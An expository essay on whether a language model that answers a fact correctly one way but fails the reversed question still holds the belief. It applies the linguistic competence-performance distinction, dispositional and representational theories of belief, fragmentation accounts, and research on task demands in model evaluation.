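# Competence and performance in interpreting inconsistent answers from language models

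## What the competence-performance distinction says

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give inconsistent answers to questions about the same fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, illustrate this with the British band Oasis. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name the band when a user asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

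The model may have no belief about Oasis and the Boardwalk, only a pattern of words that happens to yield the right answer to one question. Or it may have the belief, but something about the reversed question keeps it from showing. A wrong answer looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. Calderon and colleagues point out that a missing fact calls for a larger model or more training data, while a fact that the model stores but cannot retrieve calls for later training that improves its use of what it has. Their measurements suggest that many errors are of the second kind, although they test whether a model can reproduce a fact, which is less than having a belief.

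The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. Competence is the knowledge or capacity that explains what a system can do when nothing interferes. Performance is what the system does on a given occasion, under the constraints of that occasion. A performance factor is a cause of failure distinct from the knowledge or capacity being tested. A performance explanation of an inconsistent answer is the claim that the model has the belief, but a performance factor kept the answer from reflecting it.

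### Chomsky's definitions

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". He held that linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker who lives in a completely uniform speech community, knows its language perfectly, and is unaffected by limited memory, distraction, wandering attention or errors in applying that knowledge. He adds that these errors may be "random or characteristic", so a mistake that a speaker makes repeatedly can still be an error of performance. This matters for language models because many of their mistakes are regular.

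No real speaker fits the description. Recordings of ordinary talk are full of false starts and changes of plan in mid-sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* divides the causes into temporary circumstances, such as an interruption or drunkenness, and lasting limits on people's ability to perceive and speak. A linguist has to infer the rules of the language from this imperfect speech, as a child does when learning to talk.

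A grammar, in Chomsky's sense, is a theory of speakers' knowledge of their language. It specifies which structures the language permits, but not the steps by which a speaker or listener arrives at them. It also doesn't describe what speakers believe about their own speech, because they can be wrong about the rules they follow. What they say about those rules is still evidence about their knowledge, and sometimes very good evidence.

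### How a finite memory can hide an intact grammar

The standard illustration is a sentence with clauses nested inside clauses. English lets a speaker attach a clause to a noun, so "the man is my friend" can become "the man who the boy pointed out is my friend". The same rule applies to "the boy", which gives "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is my friend", a slightly shortened version of Chomsky's example.

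Most people lose track partway through the sentence. The listener hears three subjects, "the man", "the boy" and "the students", before any of their verbs. The verbs then come one after another, and the listener has to match them to the subjects in reverse order: the students recognized, the boy pointed out, the man is. "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" also has three clauses, but it is easier to follow because each subject gets its verb before the next clause begins.

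Chomsky calls a sentence acceptable if people find it natural and understand it immediately, without working it out on paper. He calls it grammatical if the rules of the language assign it a structure and an interpretation. The sentence about the students is barely acceptable but fully grammatical. He argues against writing the limit into the grammar because no particular rule is at fault. The difficulty comes from how rules combine, and it can arise even when each rule applies only once. A limit on memory does explain the pattern, because a listener with a fixed amount of memory can in principle follow a chain like the one about the cat and the rat to any length, while nesting eventually exceeds that memory.

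The memory explanation is specific enough to be tested. Chomsky notes that nesting seems to be hardest when a clause sits inside another clause of the same type, though he is unsure of this observation. A limit on memory size alone would not predict that pattern, so he conjectures that listeners have a separate procedure for each type of phrase and struggle to start one that is already running. *Multilinear Grammar* (2016) observes that people can handle nesting in writing and rehearsed speech that fails in conversation, since a page or screen extends memory and the reader has more time. This improvement is what one would expect if their grammar was intact and memory was the limit. In practice, people still rarely nest clauses more than three deep, according to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a text on the mathematics of language models.

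Even in this textbook case, where the line falls between competence and performance depends partly on what one already takes competence to be. *Complexity of Scrambling*, a linguistics paper on nested clauses in English and free word order in German, points out that nobody can tell in advance which properties of a language belong to competence. Suppose listeners could not manage more than one level of nesting at all. A theorist who uses context-free grammars, a common formal tool for nested structure, would have to attribute this limit to performance, because a grammar of that type cannot allow one level without allowing every level. A theorist using another type of grammar, whose own formal properties produced the limit, could attribute it to competence.

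### Knowledge, or one system among several

Philosophers dispute whether the word "knowledge" belongs in Chomsky's definition of competence. Smith (2008), in *What Remains of Our Knowledge of Language?*, describes how Chomsky himself moved away from it. He first coined the verb "cognize" for a speaker's relation to a grammar, because that relation differs from ordinary knowing, and later he denied that competence gives us knowledge *of* anything. On this view, something counts as knowledge only if there are facts that could show it to be mistaken. But a speaker's mental states determine what that speaker's language is, so there is no separate language for the speaker to get wrong, and competence is just a mechanism. John Collins, the philosopher Smith is replying to, defends this later view. He holds that several systems jointly produce a speaker's verdict on a sentence, and that the theorist's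 task is to work out what each contributes. Competence is then one of the systems the theorist distinguishes.

Smith wants to retain a role for knowledge. Speakers have intuitions about which strings of words are permissible. The grammar in the speaker's head determines whether these intuitions are right, and most of them are. They can be wrong about nested clauses, because the parser, which works out the structure of a sentence in real time, reaches its limits and the listener rejects a string that the grammar allows. *Knowledge of grammar as a propositional attitude* (2000) goes further and defends Chomsky's early claim that we know grammatical principles in much the way we know ordinary facts.

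Competence is the mechanism behind behaviour, and behaviour is only evidence about it. It is therefore also a mistake to treat competence as average behaviour with the noise removed. The blog post *Pullum on the competence-performance distinction* (2015) objects that a grammar permits countless sentences that nobody will ever utter, and that no amount of tidying up recorded speech would reveal them. For a language model, this would mean that the answer it gives most often is not necessarily what it believes.

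A commenter on that post, Colin, objects to the vocabulary because he thinks it conflates several distinctions: between a system and its output, between coarser and finer descriptions of one system, and between a body of knowledge that serves every task and the machinery that uses it in speaking or understanding. He also complains that people mostly use the distinction to close down discussion, which is close to the charge that performance is a wastebasket for awkward data. He considers the separation of knowledge from machinery an interesting empirical hypothesis, so it might be false. Some linguists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Emergentists, do doubt it. The encyclopedia quotes their view that experience of using a language shapes its structure, so that use is more than an imperfect reflection of an underlying system. This doubt has some force for language models,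 which acquire what they store by training on examples of use.

Chomsky's reason for giving up the word "knowledge" does not carry over to the case of Oasis and the Boardwalk, because there is a fact about where the band first played, and a belief about it can be wrong. The hypothesis of a common store does carry over, and it is the part that needs evidence, since anyone who offers a performance explanation has to suppose that the answers to both questions draw on one lasting state. Linguists can plausibly blame memory for the few sentences people cannot handle, because a single rule of grammar applies to indefinitely many sentences and people handle most of them without trouble, whereas a belief about one concert bears on far fewer answers.

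### From infants and apes to machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to artificial intelligence. Firestone, a psychologist, was writing mainly about neural networks that classify images. These networks made mistakes so strange that some researchers inferred a deep difference between machine and human vision. Firestone thinks they drew this inference too quickly, because creatures often know more than their behavior shows, a problem that researchers who study infants and animals have long had to deal with.

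Babies may drop their favourite toys because they do not know that unsupported objects fall, or just because they have poor control of their hands. To find out which, psychologists used a measure that did not involve hands. They timed how long infants looked at puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, and Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along.

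Nim Chimpsky is a contrasting case. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never start to speak, but they also lack the vocal tract for it. So researchers arranged for Nim to grow up in a human household and taught him American Sign Language. He picked up some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the syntax that lets signers build complex clauses. Signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, so his failure makes it safer to say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

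In both cases researchers identified an obstacle, found a test that avoided it, and accepted the result. Used this way, the distinction can rule out an excuse for failure as readily as it can provide one. Firestone also gives the everyday example of an English speaker who cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin because he does not know the language, not because of any trouble with memory or attention.

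Firestone draws three guidelines for fair comparison from experiments of this kind on machines.

1. Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture, too small for people to see, can make a network mislabel it. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks viewing the picture through a simulated retina. The changes that survived made a cat look like a dog to people as well, at least at a glance. Some of the apparent difference in processing had been a difference in eyesight.
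2. Give people the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but they have to pick from a fixed list and cannot reply that a pattern only resembles a crossword. Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, and their choices agreed with the networks' more often than chance would predict.
3. Fit the task to each party. People recognize an object in a shrinking fragment of a photograph until, at a critical size, they suddenly cannot, whereas networks seemed to get worse gradually. But the fragments came from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues selected fragments by testing the network, its accuracy fell off just as sharply.

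One failure remained after all three checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and every one stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people need six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Human limits can't explain this gap, because people did better. People and networks had the same two labels to choose from, and the simple images were not tailored to human vision. Firestone counts the failure as a real deficit in networks of that design. He allows that a gentler test might yet change this conclusion, as it might for Nim, but there are fewer ways left to explain the failure without a lack of competence.

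His guidelines are for comparing one kind of mind with another. When a model contradicts itself, the comparison is between its own answers, and its success on one question sets the standard for its failure on the other. Anyone who excuses the wrong answer still needs a reason independent of that answer, as psychologists had with infants. They had reasons other than the dropped toys to think that babies have clumsy hands.

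### How a language model answers, and four kinds of inconsistency

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is often a random draw weighted by those probabilities, which is called sampling. Predicting the next token well takes more than a table of which words tend to follow which. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that nested clauses, which require a model to track several subjects and verbs at once, make it more likely to learn hierarchical rules of grammar.

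A language model computes with two sets of numbers, its parameters and its internal activations. Training fixes the parameters, which number in the billions in a large model and normally stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are temporary values that the model computes as it processes a particular piece of text. If a model encodes the fact about Oasis, the fact is somehow in the parameters, and the model uses them to compute new activations for each question. Neither set contains a list of sentences marked true, so one cannot simply look up whether a model has beliefs.

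Inconsistency means conflicting answers to the same or an equivalent question, and it comes in four kinds.

- Across repeated runs: a user sends exactly the same words several times and gets "Oasis" on some occasions and another band on others.
- Across wordings: the model answers "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" correctly and goes wrong on "At which venue did Oasis make their live debut?"
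- Across formats: the model cannot produce the name of the band in reply to an open question, yet picks it out of four options.
- Across directions of asking: the model gets from the band to the club and cannot get from the club to the band.

Calderon and colleagues built all four into one study. They took eight answers to every question and counted the question as answered only if more than half of the gradable answers were correct. They wrote each question in two phrasings, as an open question and as multiple choice, and in both directions. They also threw out any question with more than one right answer. This matters most for reversed questions. Several bands may have made their debut at one club, so a model that named a different one would not be contradicting itself.

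One kind of inconsistency can occur without the others. In that study, the direction of asking affected most models, while phrasing had no significant effect. The kinds also call for different explanations. Where a model gives "Oasis" a probability of 95 per cent, an occasional wrong name across runs is just bad luck in the random draw. But if it splits the probability evenly between two bands, the varying answers reflect indecision already in the model. Variation across wordings, formats or directions can persist even with the random draw switched off, so a performance explanation for it must involve an obstacle other than the draw.

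## What it means to say that a belief is intact behind inconsistent answers

Take a model that gets from Oasis to the Boardwalk but names the wrong band when a user reverses the question. Let *p* be the proposition that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Someone who thinks the model believes *p* anyway can argue as follows:

1. The model gives conflicting answers about *p*.
2. It has a state that yields answers in line with *p* in normal conditions.
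3. When it gave the wrong answer, a factor distinct from that state interfered.
4. This explains the conflict better than the absence of any belief about *p*.

The conclusion is that the model probably believes *p* despite the wrong answer. Only premise 1 is an observation. Premises 2 and 3 are the performance explanation, and premise 4 is the reason for accepting it. The argument is therefore an inference to the best explanation, and it is only as strong as the comparison in premise 4.

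That comparison leaves out some other explanations. The model may believe that a different band made its debut at the club, in which case the right answer was the slip. The form of the argument gives no reason to treat the true answer, rather than the false one, as the model's belief. The wording of the reversed question may also have changed what the model believed during that conversation. Or the model may have information that it can use for one question but not the other, even though nothing has gone wrong.

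### The Robustness Strategy

Critics of the idea that language models have minds often argue in the opposite direction, from uneven performance to the absence of a capacity. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the Robustness Strategy. They introduce it with a student who does so well on arithmetic tests that the tutor thinks the student has learned arithmetic. On tests from other instructors, however, the student does no better than chance. The tutor now wonders whether the student cheated, or memorised the answers to questions that the tutor keeps reusing. For a language model, the reasoning has three steps:

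1. If the model has a certain capacity, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. It fails on some task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes on other tasks.

The last step threatens a performance explanation because it makes the wrong answer about the Boardwalk a reason to reconsider the right one, which may have come from a memorised string of words.

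One of four replies from Grzankowski and colleagues is that a failure counts against a capacity only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Here they appeal to the distinction between competence and performance. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit on perception and draw no strong conclusion about the model's cognitive abilities. In effect, they deny that being able to count is enough for the task. A defender of the belief about Oasis would likewise have to argue that believing *p* is not enough to answer the reversed question. Anyone could say this kind of thing about any failure, but it is convincing for "strawberry" because one can look up how a model divides a word into tokens without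 asking it to count anything.

They also point out that people make predictable mistakes even when they have the underlying capacity. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although the Bible story is about Noah. Early or small models often made the same mistake. The Moses question is close to the Oasis case because it involves a single fact, and we can be confident that most people who answer "two" know that fact, since they would name Noah if asked who built the ark.

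Models also make mistakes on altered versions of an old riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon then refuses to operate on the boy because he is "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models have given this answer even when the story states that the mother died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the question triggers a learned answer too quickly, as in the Moses case. If so, the same quick association might explain why models solve the original riddle, so excusing the failure this way also weakens the evidence for the capacity.

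Another reply concerns training data. Critics suspect that a model succeeds on tasks it has already seen, so they need to test it on new tasks and say how new those tasks must be. The worry is different for facts. Nobody can work out where Oasis first played by reasoning alone, so a model would have to learn the answer in training, and it would be strange to call that cheating. The test should instead require the model to use the fact in a new way.

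The remaining reply is about how closely a state must resemble human belief to count as belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. A theory that makes this discomfort part of belief may exclude language models from the start, while a very permissive theory might attribute beliefs even to chess computers. How strongly an inconsistency counts against attributing a belief to a model depends on where one's theory falls between these two.

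These replies block an inference, but none of them is evidence that a particular belief is present. Blocking the inference is enough for Grzankowski and colleagues, because they think we should attribute mental states to something that behaves as if it had them until we find a reason not to. Anyone who rejects that starting point still needs positive evidence for premise 2.

### From a grammar to a single belief

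A linguist can work out the rules of a grammar from easy sentences, then use them to say how an ideal speaker would handle a sentence that real speakers can't. A belief about a concert contains no such rules. If a model names the right club when asked where a band played, that doesn't establish how an ideal version of the model would answer when asked which band played at the club, unless we already assume that both answers draw on the same state.

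A single belief has many effects. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. She is disposed to say so when asked, to look in the fridge when she wants a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, to be surprised if the beer has gone, and to infer that there is something in the fridge. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions, which could be extended indefinitely, a dispositional stereotype. An ideal believer would conform to all of it. But the stereotype consists of what people associate with the belief, whereas Chomsky's ideal speaker comes from a theory about what is in speakers' heads. We can therefore learn what to expect of a belief by describing the ideal believer, but we can't learn what is in the model that way.

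Real believers often depart from the stereotype. Joe may not tell his guest about the beer because he is stingy, because speaking would set off a bomb, or because he has blacked out. Schwitzgebel excuses all of these departures, so they don't count against Joe's belief at all. But if Joe sincerely denies having any beer, has understood the question, and is under no outside pressure, it is natural to conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. Distraction and faulty reasoning are harder to classify. They excuse a departure less fully and can leave it vague what Joe believes.

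Schwitzgebel looks for a principle to separate the excused departures from the rest. His best candidate is that an excused failure stays within a narrow range of circumstances, so that Joe would behave normally again once the threat had gone. He decides that this adds nothing, because people make excuses for a generalisation exactly when they think the exception leaves it broadly correct. Without a firm rule, the person attributing the belief has to judge how far the failure is likely to spread and how much it matters for the purpose at hand. Schwitzgebel's example is a child who remembers reading that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is unsure whether they were refugees or warriors. We might say she believes that they landed there in 1620 if we are predicting her score in a quiz on dates, but not in another context.

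So whoever attributes a belief also decides which conditions count as normal. With people, long practice keeps this choice from being arbitrary, but we have much less practice with language models. Asking which band made its debut at a club is no stranger than asking where a band made its debut. Calling a condition normal because the model answers correctly in it would be cheating, since premise 2 would then hold for every question the model ever got right. The defender has to choose the normal conditions on other grounds, preferably before seeing the answers.

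### Beliefs as stored representations

Many philosophers think that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) defend a version of this view in *Against dispositionalism*. They hold that a belief is a relation to a structured representation, and that generalisations about how minds acquire, store and change beliefs determine what that relation is. On such a view, a belief can be literally intact behind inconsistent answers, because the representation can be in the system even when it doesn't affect a particular answer, just as a book can be on the shelf when the catalogue is wrong.

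Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, shows how a system can have a good representation and still behave badly. On Yetman's definition, an internal state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Robust behaviour is insensitive to small changes in circumstances, but it need not be successful. A traveller who lines up the compass rose backwards on a map of Toronto will reliably get lost, even if the map is accurate.

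A performance explanation of a regular mistake depends on this possibility. However, Yetman takes no position on whether the representations in language models are beliefs, and the traveller example gives a reason for caution. If he always reads the map backwards, it would be odd to say that he believes the station is where it really is. To count as a belief, stored information has to guide answers in normal conditions, so showing that it is somewhere in the model is not enough.

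*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out what more it would take. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. An experimenter can pay people according to the accuracy of their stated probabilities, to give them a reason to report what they really think, but a model cannot receive the money and it is unclear whether it would care. They therefore look for a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark to compute its output. Researchers can search for this mechanism with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

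- Accuracy: the representation should be mostly right about settled facts that the model ought to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do well. A probe can pass this test by picking up something other than truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified simple statements impressively well. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60.
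- Coherence: the representation should give the same verdict on paraphrases, opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, and logically consistent verdicts on combinations of statements. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should come out the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". This is also too weak by itself, since a probe that detected what most Westerners believe could pass.
- Uniformity: one method of reading the representation should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Marks and Tegmark found weak evidence against this, because the pattern of activations that marks truth seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Better methods might still find a uniform representation.
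- Use: the model should tend to rely on the representation in producing its answers. Researchers can test this by editing the activations so that they encode a true statement as false, and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

Coherence is a condition on the representation, so a model could contradict itself in its answers and still meet the condition, if the internal mark stayed the same and something later in the computation caused a wrong answer. The condition of use limits how often this can happen, since a mark that never affected the answers would not be a belief, however accurate it was. If the mark itself flips when someone rephrases the statement, premise 2 is doubtful, because there is no single state for anything to interfere with.

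The reversed question is harder to fit into this scheme. A probe needs a statement, so an experimenter would have to show the model the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and see whether the model marks it as true. A positive result would show that the model recognises the fact when shown it, but not that the fact was available when the model had to name the band.

Herrmann and Levinstein also note that a deployed model may temporarily update its beliefs based on what it reads in a conversation, even though its parameters stay fixed. They leave open how stable its beliefs ought to be over time. If a leading question changed the model's internal mark, the wrong answer would express what the model believed at that moment, so it could not be excused as a performance error.

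### Masked dispositions

A glass packed in foam doesn't break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile. The foam masks its disposition to break without removing it. If believing something consists in having certain dispositions, a defender of the model can treat its wrong answer the same way. On this view, the model is still disposed to answer in line with *p*, but something about the reversed question masks that disposition.

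Philosophers disagree about which dispositions matter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who counts someone as believing *p* if they tend to do what would get them what they want in a world where *p* and the rest of their beliefs were true. Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised at the missing beer. A language model may have none of these experiential dispositions.

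The comparison with packing also has a weakness. Foam is separate from the glass and removable, but when a model fails on a reversed question, the cause may lie in the same parameters as the supposed belief. If a material shattered when struck from the left but never when struck from the right, we could say that it is fragile and that something masks its fragility on one side, but it would be simpler to say that it is fragile in one direction. Schwitzgebel readily excuses Joe for hindrances outside him, but less readily for a failure in his own reasoning.

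In many mixed cases, Schwitzgebel would give up asking what the person really believes. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when she talks about a male anarchist. She is equally confident when she states the rule and when she breaks it, so it would be wrong to describe her as 60 per cent sure of it. Schwitzgebel says she is in between believing the rule and not believing it, and that once we have described her dispositions there are no further facts to report. In his view, there is no "warehouse" that stores the belief while her behaviour varies.

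He mentions that people often recognise an answer they could not have produced, as he does with the last names of many acquaintances from college. On this view, a model that picks Oasis out of four options but cannot name the band in reply to an open question may also be in between, with its belief neither intact nor absent.

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and experience. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he objects that representationalism assumes too much about how minds are built. He can still allow some performance explanations, because potential behaviour counts. If a model would answer correctly once a particular obstacle were removed, that is a fact about its dispositions.

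Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, judge a model's beliefs entirely by its answers. They quote Schwitzgebel's condition that a model that believes *p* consistently outputs *p*, or something that agrees with it, when directly asked. They gave models sets of statements such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings", and measured how often a model that accepted the two premises also accepted the conclusion. A model that accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion lost points, whatever the reason, so the measure is easy to apply but cannot distinguish a missing belief from a masked one. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that answers to questions give only limited evidence of belief.

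### Belief as the best prediction of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this account for language models. If the account is right, a belief cannot stay intact separately from behaviour, because having the belief just is behaving as the attribution predicts. Attributing the belief can still be useful for predicting the model's behaviour after it gives a wrong answer.

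Attributing to the model the belief that *p*, together with a difficulty in getting from clubs to bands, predicts both of its answers, but so does the simpler hypothesis that the model has learned to reply "the Boardwalk" to one type of question. The attribution is justified only if it predicts more, for instance that the model will include the club in a list of places connected with Oasis, or correct a user who says the band made its debut somewhere else. If these predictions succeed, the wrong answer is an exception to a useful generalisation. As exceptions accumulate, the attribution predicts less, and on Dennett's account the model has the belief to a lesser extent.

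This is a demanding standard for current systems. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, language models' beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend far more on context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. For Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Donald Davidson, another philosopher who tied belief to interpretation, held that having any beliefs at all requires coherence, so for him widespread contradiction would leave no beliefs to interpret.

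### Information that is available for one question and not for another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, offer a way to describe inconsistent answers without first deciding whether the subject believes *p*. They start with telephone books. In the early 1980s, hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed the entries by number. These contained the same listings as ordinary phone books, but a hacker could use one to find out at once who had a given number instead of searching through hundreds of pages.

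Human memory can be like this too. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans, scratches his head and cannot come up with it. Does he believe that the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden? If belief meant being able to answer the corresponding questions, a yes would wrongly predict that he can answer both and a no that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of Jack's mind has to specify which information is available to him under which conditions. They set this out in what they call an access table. One for the model might look like this:

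| Question put to the model | Information available for answering it |
|---|---|
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? | Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk |
| Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | None that is relevant |

A model with this table gets the reversed question wrong because the information is not available for that purpose. This need not be a malfunction, just as a phone book sorted by name is not broken for being hard to search by number. Explaining the error doesn't require supposing that the model has a single belief it failed to express.

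The same method covers answers that contradict each other outright. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but who helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Calling her confused, or saying that she believes both things, would not distinguish her from a witness who picks beardless men and helps to draw bearded ones. An access table does, because it specifies what each witness relies on in each situation.

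In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo extend this to degrees of belief. Instead of a single function that assigns probabilities to propositions, they use a family of such functions, one for each condition of choice. A model might then give *p* a probability of 0.95 when the question starts from the band and 0.1 when it starts from the club. Each assignment could be coherent by itself, even though the two differ.

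A table with a separate row for every question would fit any set of answers without explaining them. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to account for as much of the subject's behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. Going by Calderon and colleagues' results, a separate row is worth having for each direction in which a question can be asked, but probably not for each phrasing.

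We can still attribute beliefs to a subject described by an access table. Elga and Rayo deny that having information available in some condition is enough for believing it. They suggest using Schwitzgebel's approach, on which we attribute the belief if the table predicts enough of the dispositions associated with it. The table doesn't specify how the subject's mind works, so it can be correct whether or not the subject had stored the information in advance. Similarly, customers who want a book quickly don't care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. Others want more detail about the mechanism. Schwarz thinks that dividing a mind into fragments is promising but still a crude simplification, and *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an approach based on how thinkers process their representations.

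A performance explanation is a claim about that mechanism. If it is true, removing the obstacle would fill the empty row without anyone teaching the model about Oasis. This can happen to people too. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". "Dreamt" does, and readers who had to search for it already knew the word and how to spell it. On Elga and Rayo's account, solving the puzzle only makes that information available for a new purpose.

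## Which obstacles count as performance factors in a language model

When people make mistakes, we usually have some idea of what got in the way, such as an overloaded memory, a distraction or an unsteady hand. It is less obvious that anything can get in the way of a language model, and the linguist Roni Katzir has argued that nothing does. He holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so any failure is a failure of competence. People who misread a sentence may recover if they have more time, but he thinks extra time and resources do not help a language model. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, take his reasoning to be that a model's design, its parameters and the preceding text together determine the probabilities it computes for the next token, and that it always carries out this computation.

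That description of how models work is fair, but it rules out fewer obstacles than it seems to. A computation can run exactly as designed and still be too short for the problem, or contain two processes that push towards different answers. A question may also require something besides the capacity that the researcher wants to test.

### Competence under ideal conditions

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They leave out the word "knowledge" because a critic might say it properly applies only to people. Their term for a performance factor is "auxiliary factor".

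Millière and Rathkopf argue that their account does not assume a human kind of mind, with separate faculties that can hold each other back. It relies on a much weaker claim, that any explanation of how a mechanism works picks out a few causes and assumes the rest will stay stable or matter little. When that assumption fails, behaviour can get worse even though the mechanism is still there. For example, an animal that recognises itself in a mirror may not remove a mark from its face because it has no motive to. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude.

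"Ideal conditions" must have some limit, because any model would count as competent if they could include being told the answer. Millière and Buckner (2024) add in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a supposed limit on performance needs independent evidence. Otherwise, it becomes an ad hoc way to protect a theory. They note that researchers rarely provide such evidence even for people.

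The definition also fits beliefs awkwardly because it ties competence to success. A model that firmly stores the false proposition that some other band debuted at the Boardwalk will fail the standard of answering correctly, but it may still have a belief. Most of the evidence about obstacles comes from skills such as grammar and analogy, and what hinders the use of a skill may not hinder the expression of a belief.

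Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models: extra demands that a task makes, limits on computation when the model answers, and interference between mechanisms.

### Questions that demand more than the capacity under test

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, informally describe a task demand as a feature of a task that poses challenges unrelated to the capacity researchers want to measure. A task with fewer demands isn't necessarily easier. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a demand on reading.

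Grammar is the best-studied example. One way to test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects is to compare the probabilities it assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Another is to show it both sentences and ask which is better English, with "1" or "2" as the answer. The second test requires the model to interpret the question and report a verdict as well as track agreement.

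Hu and Levy compared these approaches in three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), and judge sentences that differed in one point of grammar, both one at a time and in pairs. For each task, they read the probabilities directly and tried three styles of prompt.

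The direct method gave the best score in nearly every comparison. Models that did better than chance on the prompted grammar questions also improved when they were given both sentences at once. Across individual items, the prompted answers agreed less with the direct measurements as the prompts and tasks moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the grammatical generalisation.

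Hu and Frank asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they hurt younger children more. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared direct probabilities with prompted judgments. In two other domains, they compared choosing between fixed answers with producing an answer freely. Infants of six to nine months cannot yet talk but can look towards an object that someone names, so choosing between answers may likewise reveal an ability in a model that is hidden when it has to produce the answer itself.

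The gap between the easier and the more demanding method shrank as models grew. The effect was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046). It also appeared during the training of one model, OLMo 7B, where the less demanding method showed good performance earlier on both tasks that Hu and Frank tried. This pattern supports the idea of a task demand because it shows more than that one test is easier than another. It also suggests that when a model fails a plainly worded question, the wording is less likely to be the cause if the model is very large than if it has a billion parameters.

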